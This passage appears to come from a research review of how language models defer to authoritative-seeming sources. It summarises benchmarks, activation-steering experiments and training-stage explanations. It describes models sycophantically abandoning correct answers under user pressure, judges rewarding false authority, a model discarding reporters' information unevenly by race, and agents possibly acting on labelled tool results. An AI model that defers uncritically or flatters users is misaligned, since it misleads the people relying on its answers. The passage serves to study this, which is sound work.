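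*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) examines this question in literature search. A model receives a query and ten papers and must recommend the paper that best answers the query. One version of the prompt does not mention prestige. Another tells the model to disregard fame, institutions and citation counts, and the strictest also tells it to ignore venues and judge by the abstract alone. A model can largely tell from an abstract whether a paper fits a query, so an author's fame should add little. Citation counts may be more relevant, because someone who asks for the best paper may reasonably want one that other researchers have relied on.

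### Reliability that models leave unused

Models can also give a good source too little weight. The 13 models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones. The researchers had the models rate each site before revising an answer, to test whether the models lacked knowledge of which sites are reliable or had it but failed to use it.

The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' measured reliability, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. So the models judged the sites only moderately well, and only partly used those judgements when revising. Together, these two weaknesses left a correlation of just 0.09 between revisions and measured reliability, even with a prompt that drew attention to reliability.

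Even a perfect reader would not reach 1, because the right revision also depends on how far the first answer was from the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore compared cases with the same question and claim but different sites. With an ordinary prompt, models revised their answers more when the claim came from the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling the sites apart. When shown false figures, GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

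This seems to conflict with the strong preferences that Khan's and Schuster's teams found, but in their experiments the model had to choose between competing sources shown side by side. Here it saw one claim from one site, and all the sites were news sites. A model may rank a government agency above an anonymous account and still treat good and bad newspapers alike.

A model given only a news site's name must also recall how accurate the site has been. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, put each source's record in the prompt. Six models read a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of a river's level over 20 weeks. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10, no better than a coin toss. Guan measured how much more a model believed a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others explained events in the village, either by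 natural causes (a summer fever came from the goat pens) or by spiritual ones (it came from spirits at the burial ground).

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

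*Extra belief in a claim, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it.*

If both outcomes in a river forecast start out equally likely, a model should have about 90% confidence in the better forecaster's prediction and 50% in the other's. The gap should therefore be roughly 40 points, or slightly less because the record is short. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama used about half of the available evidence or less.

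There is no such benchmark for the causes of a fever, because skill at forecasting a river may be no evidence of knowledge about goats. Llama gave the forecasting record little weight on questions that weren't about the river, which may have been the most sensible response of the six models.

The models gave the claims about spirits almost no chance to begin with, between 0 and 7 out of 100, but this explains little of the low figures for Haiku and Sonnet. If a source is right 90% of the time and that record applies to the claim, its word should raise a starting belief of 5% to about 32%. Qwen started at zero, so its low starting point could explain its result.

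Guan's follow-up supports this reading. When the prompt cast the model as a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist, starting beliefs rose to between 26 and 63. Qwen then gave the record of river forecasts slightly more weight on claims about spirits than on claims about natural causes. Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek still gave it much less weight on claims about spirits, apparently because they did not treat river forecasts as relevant to spirits.

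The forecasters' explanations of their methods also affected the models' answers. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave his record 5 to 18 points less weight on natural causes, although the log was the same.

Guan also tested the effect of a job title alone, with no track record given. An earlier international study had found that people considered vague New Age statements more credible from a particle physicist than from a spiritual leader. Guan tested the six models in two prompt formats, and they rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the 12 combinations of model and format. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, they rated the physicist higher in ten of the 12. All the statements were meaningless, so neither speaker deserved much belief. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the vocabulary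 matched the speaker, but Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the result may not generalise.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* describes a more extreme underuse, in which a model discards a report altogether. In its urn game, reporters told the truth 80% of the time, but the prompt did not say so, and the model had to estimate their reliability before using a report. Models often answered exactly 0.5, as if the report carried no information.

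OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, discarded reports from 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess reporters, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable on average (0.85) than white reporters (0.81). Counting the discarded reports, the averages were 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white reporters. The gap in discarded reports was smaller for reporters with a prestigious job. The model discarded 27% of reports from a Black male professor and 10% from a white one.

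Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded about three-quarters of reports whether the reporter was Black or white. The larger GPT-5.6 Terra discarded white reporters' reports somewhat more often than Black reporters'.

The models' most common justification was that they had no track record for the reporter. That does not justify 0.5, because few people who have just looked at a chip would name the wrong colour half the time. It also does not justify the difference between Black and white reporters, since none of them had a track record.

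Adding instructions made Luna discard even more reports. When Luna was set to reason briefly, warning it that reports are not always accurate raised the share it discarded from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white reporters. When the prompt said to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group.

Feedback worked better. In a 12-round version, the researchers scored the model's estimate each round and then revealed the chip. Luna's estimate of the reporter's reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true 0.8. By the last rounds, in four of the five models tested, estimates for Black and white reporters with identical records differed by at most 0.02.

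## What a source label does inside the model

If a model follows a "verified source" for the same reason that it agrees with its user, training it to disagree with users should fix both habits. Kumar and Chopra tested whether the reason is the same in September 2026. They compared how eight models responded to claims from a "verified source" and claims from the user, then altered the internal activity of the five models whose weights anyone can download.

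### A verified source and a confident user

Each trivia question came with two options, and the model had to answer in one short sentence. One prompt added a note attributing the wrong option to "the verified source". In another, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of the same option.

| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Flip rate after the source's note | Effect of the user's claim, as a share of the source's effect |
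|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9% | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53% | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18% | 82.8% | about equal |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 44.7% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3% | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

The source had far more effect than the user on four of the eight models, and somewhat more on Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1. Grok-4.20, made by xAI, hardly reacted to the self-declared expert but gave up 87.5% of its right answers to the source. It was right about 91% of the time without a note, so on average a source would have to be right more often than that to justify switching. OLMo-3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, had good reason to take a source's word. Without a note it was wrong on 53% of questions, which is no better than guessing between two options, so many of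 its right answers were probably luck. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro reacted to neither claim, though the scoring program could interpret only 77% of its replies.

Every note named the same wrong answer, but notes with stronger wording changed more of the models' answers. In all five downloadable models, the note that "one source suggests" the wrong answer changed the fewest answers, and the note citing a verified source changed the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after the hedged note, 21% when the note "strongly suggested" it, and about two-thirds of the time when the note cited a verified source.

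### Finding a direction and removing it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen3.5-27B). Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, which the next layer takes as input. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space that corresponds to some feature of the text.

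To find the direction for a source's endorsement, Kumar and Chopra ran a model on many questions with and without the note. They recorded the activations at the same layer and position, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Details specific to a single question, such as the moons of Uranus, largely average out, leaving the typical shift that the note causes. They scaled this shift to length 1 to get the source direction, v. They computed a user direction in the same way from prompts containing the user's claim.

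A direction could accompany deference without causing it, so they removed each direction while the model was answering and checked whether its answers changed. If h is the model's activation, removal replaces it with

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The dot product h·v multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It measures how far h points along v. Setting α = 1 removes the part of h along v and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if h is (10, 2) and v is (1, 0), then h·v is 10 and the new activation h′ is (0, 2).

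| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with the wrong source | Change in agreement with the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. On questions that Kumar and Chopra had not used in the fitting, Qwen3.5 sided with the wrong source 86.5% of the time before the removal and 13.9% after. As a control, they removed a direction that separates the model's usual assistant manner from the characters it can play, and this changed agreement by less than 3 points in these three models.

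The experiment shows that a model can still defer to a source after the user direction is removed. In OLMo-3.1, agreement with the user held up much less well when the source direction was removed, falling at least as much as it did when the user direction was removed.

### How nearly parallel directions can have different effects

The source and user directions point almost the same way. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it was 0.91 in Qwen3.5, 0.995 in GPT-OSS and 0.90 in OLMo-3.1. We might expect removing one to remove most of the other and have much the same effect.

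A made-up example shows why this need not happen. Suppose activations have only two numbers. The first is large when somebody has endorsed an answer, and the second is positive if that was a source and negative if it was a user. A source's note produces (10, 2) and a user's claim produces (10, −2), which gives a cosine of 0.92. Removing the source direction from the source's (10, 2) leaves (0, 0), but removing the user direction leaves roughly (0.8, 3.8). The first number has almost gone, while the second has grown from 2 to 3.8. If later layers use the second number to choose an answer, the model will keep following the source.

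Kumar and Chopra propose an explanation of this kind, in which the two directions share a large component for the presence of an endorsement and differ in a small component for the speaker. They did not test the two components separately, but they found some support for a shared one. They took a closely related direction, fitted on notes endorsing right answers as well as wrong ones, and added it in conversations where a user kept insisting on a false premise. GPT-OSS then gave in 91% of the time, up from 39%, although no source was involved. But in a transcript they print from that setting, the model falls into repetitive loops, so part of the increase may reflect damage to the model.

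The removal experiment also has a weakness, because its two prompts differ in more than the speaker. The source's note stated the answer flatly before the question, while the user's claim came after the question and expressed some doubt. Kumar and Chopra therefore wrote matched prompts in which either "a verified expert source" or "the user" made exactly the same statement.

They also built a new direction for these prompts. From 800 questions, they calculated the average shift caused by a source's endorsement, s, and the average shift caused by a user's, u, across all the words of the endorsement. They then took the difference s − u and removed the part that lay along the average of s and u, to eliminate the component the two shifts shared. Adding or subtracting the result at the words of the endorsement, which they call an attribution patch, changes the signal for who is speaking without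 changing the text.

On 512 new questions, patching the source's prompt toward the user lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the source and user prompts. Patching the user's prompt toward the source raised agreement by similar amounts, while patching random words changed agreement in Qwen3.5 by at most about half a point. The patching results are better evidence than the removals because Kumar and Chopra fixed the patching settings before the test, but chose the layers for the removals that gave the largest effects.

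The method did not work on every model. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced agreement with the source by 70 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did, so we cannot attribute the effect to the source signal. In Gemma-4, Kumar and Chopra found a direction that followed the strength of the note's wording, but removing a version of it only reduced agreement with the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8%. Source labels strongly influence Gemma-4, so the signal must have a form that a single averaged direction does not capture.

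Each of these source tests used one endorsement in one exchange. When Kumar and Chopra put the endorsement in a block formatted as a retrieved document, removing the source direction still reduced agreement by 22 to 31 points in four models. But no model ran a search or acted on what it read, so the experiments do not show how an agent would behave.

### Does the right answer disappear?

The conclusions of *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) seem to conflict with these. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four-option medical questions, with wrong hints from the same four ranks that Mammen's team used.

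The researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the earlier layers, the hint had no visible effect. At layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen, the physician's wrong answer became more probable than the right one.

Joswin and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the right answer from the activations on questions without a hint. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erases the right answer.

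"Erases" is probably too strong. A probe that scores below chance is reading the hinted answer where the right one used to be. This shows that the answer the model is about to give has changed, but the model may still have the knowledge in another form or at another position. One of the paper's examples suggests this. Asked about a diabetic patient's urine, Gemma worked out the right values with the physician's hint, just as it did without one, and then chose an option that contradicted them.

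Joswin and colleagues' result on directions is harder to reconcile with Kumar and Chopra's. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations without the hint from its activations with the physician's hint. When they added this difference to the activations for the same question without the hint, the model switched to the hinted answer 63% to 82% of the time. When they instead added the average difference across all questions, it switched at most 7% of the time, no more often than with a random vector. They infer that models have no general "trust more" direction.

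Work on persuasion suggests why the average failed. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models passages arguing for a wrong option, some of which appealed to the source's credibility. They traced most of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. In Llama-3 the most important head was in layer 17, where Joswin and colleagues saw the answer change. This head copies whichever option it attends to, and its output falls near the corner of a four-cornered pyramid that corresponds to that option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the right option's corner to the wrong one's.

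Many such jumps, some toward B and others toward C or D, would largely cancel out when averaged. Kumar and Chopra's questions had only two options, so any push away from the right answer was toward the wrong one. When they added their averaged direction to prompts with no note, it overturned between 16% and 59% of right answers in four models.

Another difference is that Joswin and colleagues only added their averages, while Kumar and Chopra got their largest effects by removing theirs. To follow a hint, a model needs to register both that a physician endorsed an option and which option it was. An averaged direction might contain only the first. Removing it would then stop the model from following the hint, but adding it to a prompt with no hint would give the model nothing to follow. Joswin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since the average shifts for all four ranks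 shared a large component, and the physician's shift differed from the others along that component.

The teams may also have been looking at different stages. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on questions with and without a user's wrong opinion. They copied the activations at the final token from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer. The opinion began to affect the output around layer 12, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. The logit lens misses the earlier stage because it detects only information already in the form of an answer. Disabling a small set of early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion.

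Kumar and Chopra intervened at layer 5 of 64 in Qwen3.5 and layer 22 of 64 in OLMo-3.1, possibly also before the answer is settled. Timing is a less convincing explanation for GPT-OSS, where they intervened at layer 16 of 24. Chen and colleagues also studied only users' opinions. A direct test would be to remove an averaged source direction from Joswin and colleagues' models on four-option questions, which none of these teams did.

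### Reputations stored for news outlets

A newspaper, unlike an unnamed "verified source", has a reputation of its own. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied how vision-language models, which read images as well as text, store the reputations of news outlets. They made screenshots of invented articles on subjects such as a reservoir repair, changed only the masthead, and asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source".

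For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of a yes ranged from about 550 to 1 in favour for the *New York Times* to about 100 to 1 against for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. Logos with no printed name beside them produced a similar ranking. One clear error was the *Daily Mail*, which the model considered credible but the website rates low.

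This result looks much better than the weak link between reliability and revisions that Ashkinaze's team found, but the tasks differ. Liao and Cao chose outlets from the two ends of the scale and asked about the outlets themselves, not about a particular claim.

Liao and Cao also rewrote the articles so that some cited named sources and public records, while others used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet influenced the model's judgement about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The model still answered yes when a badly sourced article carried a reputable outlet's name, and no when a well-sourced article carried a disreputable one's. Liao and Cao see this as deference to the outlet over the evidence, but they asked the model about the source, and a newspaper's record is better evidence about the newspaper than a single article is.

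When the researchers followed up by asking whether the article cited specific sources or records, the model's answer depended on the text, not the outlet's name. Telling the model to weigh only the evidence reduced the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets by 89%. The model could therefore assess the sourcing but gave it less weight by default.

To find where the model forms this judgement, Liao and Cao copied activations between screenshots that differed only in the masthead. This had almost no effect before layer 19 of 28 but transferred most of the difference by layer 21. Differences in sourcing transferred at the same layers and just as efficiently. The outlet and the evidence therefore seem to feed into a single judgement, and the outlet counts for more because it causes a larger shift. Pushing the activations for reputable outlets along a low-credibility direction reduced the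 gap by 41%. The same direction lowered the ratings of reputable outlets that Liao and Cao had not used to find it.

Other signs of authority had much less effect. In seven models, neither a byline naming the journalist Bob Woodward nor a quotation from a credentialed expert ever outweighed the sourcing. The masthead outweighed it in five models and the web address in four. A physician's hint had a strong effect in the medical tests. The byline may have had less effect because it is weak evidence of whether the outlet as a whole is credible.

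### Why training against sycophancy may leave source deference in place

Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that the signal for a source is partly separate from the signal for a user. If so, a model could learn to discount its user but still follow sources. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 fit this pattern, since the user's claim did not raise their rate of wrong answers by even one percentage point, while the verified source raised it by 34.5 and 79.6 points, respectively. The comparison does not show whether training against sycophancy caused this pattern.

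Kumar and Chopra also tried a standard method of reducing sycophancy, which adds a direction fitted on examples of sycophancy. This lowered agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points in three models. However, it lowered agreement with users by less than 3 points, so the result is little evidence of how a successful treatment for sycophancy would affect deference to sources.

Shapira and colleagues argue that agreeing with a user's false claim is one case of a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains. In one experiment, they told four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, that only a private grader would see the answer. The models followed the user's mistake about as often as when the user would see the answer, which suggests that seeking the user's approval was not the main reason. When a user and a trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers in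 the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

The team also looked for the weights responsible in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of agreement with users, they picked the 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should reduce that agreement most without disturbing other behaviour. After they set these weights to zero, the models agreed with users less, and their general abilities hardly changed. But the models also accepted fewer claims from experts, reference works and tools, including correct claims that would have fixed their mistakes.

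When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only examples of deference to sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. With new examples of agreement with users, they found 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviours therefore share only some of their weights, which fits Kumar and Chopra's idea of a shared component and a smaller one for the speaker.

Training that weakened the shared component would reduce both agreement with users and deference to sources, while training that affected only the component specific to users would leave deference to sources intact. Even agreement with users has more than one mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that Llama relied on largely different attention heads when a user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer than when the user named an answer.

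Shapira and colleagues tested system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, and these also made models less likely to accept answers from trustworthy sources. Neither they nor Kumar and Chopra trained a model against sycophancy and then measured its deference to sources. A developer who measures only agreement with users could therefore miss that a model still defers to any page marked as verified, or that it has started to reject corrections it should accept.

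## How training could produce deference

Several parts of training could teach a model to follow source labels, and they would differ in which labels the model learns to follow and when the habit appears.

### Learning from text which sources are useful

Knowing who made a claim helps a model predict text if some sources' claims agree with the rest of its training data more often than others' do. A date of birth from a civil registry will probably turn up again in other documents, while one from an anonymous post may not. If models learn deference this way, they should show it by the end of pretraining, and they should favour sources whose claims other texts repeat, whether or not the claims are true.

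In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can create such a habit from nothing. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and data with six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names with random aliases such as "xyz", then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset).

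The first stage trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and, as separate items, on definitions linking an alias to a real name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag were always right, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag were always wrong, so one might link abc to Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

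In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions for new aliases and new people, about 320 with each tag, all correct. Because the data contained no questions, nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. But it later answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model had learned how much to learn from each source without any procedure designed to teach it that.

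They also varied how well the tags predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model showed misplaced deference, because the tags affected its answers more than the truth did. Asked who an alias stood for, it was more likely to repeat a false definition with the reliable tag than a true one with the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the false definition.

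On direct questions about who an alias stood for, however, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable tag. But the reliable tag did best when the researchers merged the two stages into one, and they have no explanation for the difference.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be because larger models have learned more about the people involved. A model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom.

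The effect shrank as the batch size (the number of examples a model processes before each update to its weights) increased. When a batch contained nearly the whole dataset, the effect almost disappeared, but the model also did worse on every kind of question, so larger batches may not have specifically reduced the influence of the tags.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction better aligned with that of questions about the same person, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The model probably did not look up the source when it answered, because in the standard set-up, probes of its activations could not recover which tag an alias's definition had carried. Hovland and Weiss's readers seem to have lost track of sources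 in a similar way.

Deference to a note in a prompt is somewhat different, because the model reads the label and the claim together just before answering. The researchers also tested this by placing each definition directly before the question. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, and it did the same with new aliases.

All of this work used artificial data. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that documents in real pretraining usually come with no record of their source, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. This may help explain why the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones.

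In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched one trained without domains on 50% more text.

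Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from grouping documents by domain, not from the meaning of the names. After training, however, the names did affect the model's answers. With no domain in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Starting the prompt with the trivia site factmonster.com raised this to 60.9%, while starting it with the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%.

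A domain name can therefore affect how much of its own knowledge a model uses. Even made-up domains such as factquizmaster.com raised the model's average score across ten tests slightly, from 56.7% to 57.2%, but they made almost no difference to a model trained without domains. A site that does not exist has no track record, so the model must have been responding to the words in its name. The preference that Schuster and colleagues found for invented government agencies must also have been a response to the words in their names. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether their model accepts a false claim more readily from a trusted domain, or study what happens to this effect in later training.

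Relying on labels can also make a model worse at working out what kind of text a prompt contains. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this effect in models trained with such labels on artificial languages when the prompt was short. The disadvantage disappeared with longer prompts.

Trained models also show traces of how people write about sources. Wikipedia's editors mark unsupported sentences with "Citation needed". *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that every model tested except the smallest Llama picked such sentences as needing a citation more often than people did, and two picked them over 25% more often. The paper attributes this to how common the label is in training data, but it does not compare models before and after training.

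### Rewarding answers that cite authorities

If preference training causes deference, deference should rise during that stage, and the people or models that compare answers should favour answers that rely on authorities.

The evidence that human raters do this is weak. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how people and language models choose between answers to scientific questions. People preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider variety of sources. Some of the models' preferences about citations were stronger than people's, even though the models could not see the sources. These preferences varied with the model and the dataset.

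Model judges may reward appeals to authority more than human raters do. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added statements that lent false authority to wrong answers and asked reasoning models to judge them. The judges' accuracy held up fairly well on datasets of human preferences but fell more on factual questions. In a chemistry example, DeepSeek-R1 first judged correctly, then deferred to the wrong answer with the authoritative citation. Training a model on that judgment would reward the wrong answer.

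Reward models, which developers train to imitate raters' choices, have related weaknesses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges disagreed with people in more than half of the comparisons that tested for vagueness or jargon, and traced such biases to the training data. This is only indirect evidence about deference to prestigious sources, because jargon can make an answer sound expert without naming an authority.

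These studies concern what an answer looks like. A model rewarded for citing journals learns to cite them, but not necessarily to believe a journal quoted in its prompt. To teach that belief, raters would have to compare an answer that follows a source in the prompt with one that contradicts it, and prefer the first even when the source is wrong. Something similar does happen with users. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which answer people prefer. Preference training can therefore teach sycophancy directly, but deference to outside sources only indirectly.

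### Learning to use documents and to rank instructions

Developers also train models to answer from retrieved documents and tool results. If the documents used in training are nearly always right, the model gets little practice in recognizing when they are wrong.

Suppose a model trains on two-answer questions. Each question comes with a document, and the documents are right 95% of the time. The model is 99% sure of its own answer on a fifth of the questions and 60% sure on the rest, and its confidence is accurate. If it always follows the document, it scores 95%. If it gives its own answer when it is 99% sure and follows the document otherwise, it scores 95.8%, so learning when to disagree adds less than one percentage point.

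If the finished model reads web pages that are right only 60% of the time, always following them gives a score of 60%, while keeping the answers it is sure of gives 67.8%. Always following the source barely lowered the score in training, but here it lowers it by nearly eight points.

If this account is right, we should expect models to defer to anything that looks like a retrieved document, largely regardless of the name on it, and to defer more once developers introduce this kind of training. Kumar and Chopra tested only finished models, so their experiments cannot show whether deference increases with such training.

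Training models to rank instructions could also produce deference, if models mistake the authority to give instructions for reliability about facts. Suppose a museum's chatbot has a system message that instructs it to answer in French and says the museum closes at six. The museum is entitled to choose the language, so the chatbot should use French even if a web page contains an instruction to switch. But the closing time is a factual claim, and the message may be out of date. A visitor who has just read a sign on the door saying "closing at five today" has less authority over the chatbot but better evidence about the closing time.

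An instruction's priority depends on the sender's role, whatever the subject, while a source's reliability varies with the subject. A model that confuses priority with reliability could believe everything in the system message because it has learned to follow its instructions, or dismiss a web page's facts because it has learned to ignore the page's commands.

Some sentences are both instructions and evidence. If the museum writes "treat the attached price list as correct", the chatbot should quote those prices because the museum has told it to. The sentence is also some evidence that the prices are right, because the museum should know them, but they could still be wrong.

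An experimenter could test for this confusion by putting the same false claim, with the same source label, in the system message, the user's message and a tool result. If training taught the model only to rank instructions, the model should be no more inclined to believe the claim in the system message than it was before that training. Kumar and Chopra propose a related test that would keep a tool's claim fixed while changing its attributed source, and then change whether the claim is correct. They suggest running it in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, to see whether a change in the agent's answer also changes its actions.

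### What people write about AI models

The web also contains reviews of AI models, benchmark results and complaints about their invented citations. A model pretrained on this text could learn a reputation for ChatGPT or Claude much as it learns one for the *New York Times*.

These reputations would be out of date, because a model cannot have read about systems released after its training data was collected. Models trained on similar web data should also rank the names similarly, but models acting as reviewers show no shared ranking. This is evidence against web opinion being a strong common influence, although later training could hide its effect.

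Researchers could use Krasheninnikov and colleagues' design to test directly whether reputation alone is enough to produce deference. They could fine-tune a model on articles that praise one invented AI system and criticise another, without showing either system's answers, and then see whether the model favours the praised system's claims.

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

The best way to separate these causes is to test one model after each stage of training, which is possible when developers publish the intermediate versions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests three small models this way for sycophancy. Between pretraining and preference training, these models go through instruction tuning, in which they learn to imitate good replies to requests.

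In one test, the models answered questions in mathematics and medicine, and a simulated user then challenged their answers. The table gives the share of challenges that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
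| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Yang and colleagues also tested agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. Across the three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, so they conclude that it is not the main cause. However, other models wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training.

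Some of their challenges came close to testing deference to sources. The user might simply disagree, claim to be an expert, give an argument, or cite an invented paper with a journal and abstract. The figures in the table combine all four, so they do not show at which stage the invented papers became persuasive.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In their test, the model abandoned right answers 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. Their simulated user pressured the model with lines such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", while Yang's simulated user proposed a specific wrong answer, often with fabricated support. Preference training may have made the model more likely to give in to pressure without making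 it much more likely to accept apparent evidence.

Blank and colleagues also traced the increase to the preference data, much of which paired a preferred answer from a large Qwen model with a rejected answer from a small one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

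The full preference dataset had about 260,000 examples. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. The model had learned to agree sycophantically from answers on unrelated subjects. Deference to sources could spread from one model to another in the same way, though the researchers did not test this.

The kind of preference data also matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options through the training of two related models. The bias was flat in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct until preference training, when it jumped. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same stages. The Instruct model's preference training used rankings of chat replies, while the Think model's used rankings of reasoning quality.

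In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. Pretraining is therefore a plausible origin for deference too, but the researchers compared overall patterns of bias, which do not show where any single bias came from.

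None of these comparisons isolates the cause of deference to named sources. OLMo-3.1-32B usually deferred to Kumar and Chopra's verified-source notes, and its developer publishes the model's intermediate versions. It would be fairly easy to give each version the same notes and see when the deference appears. Finding out which data causes it would require retraining with different data, as Blank and colleagues did when they swapped the labels.

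### Where the parallel with human prestige fails

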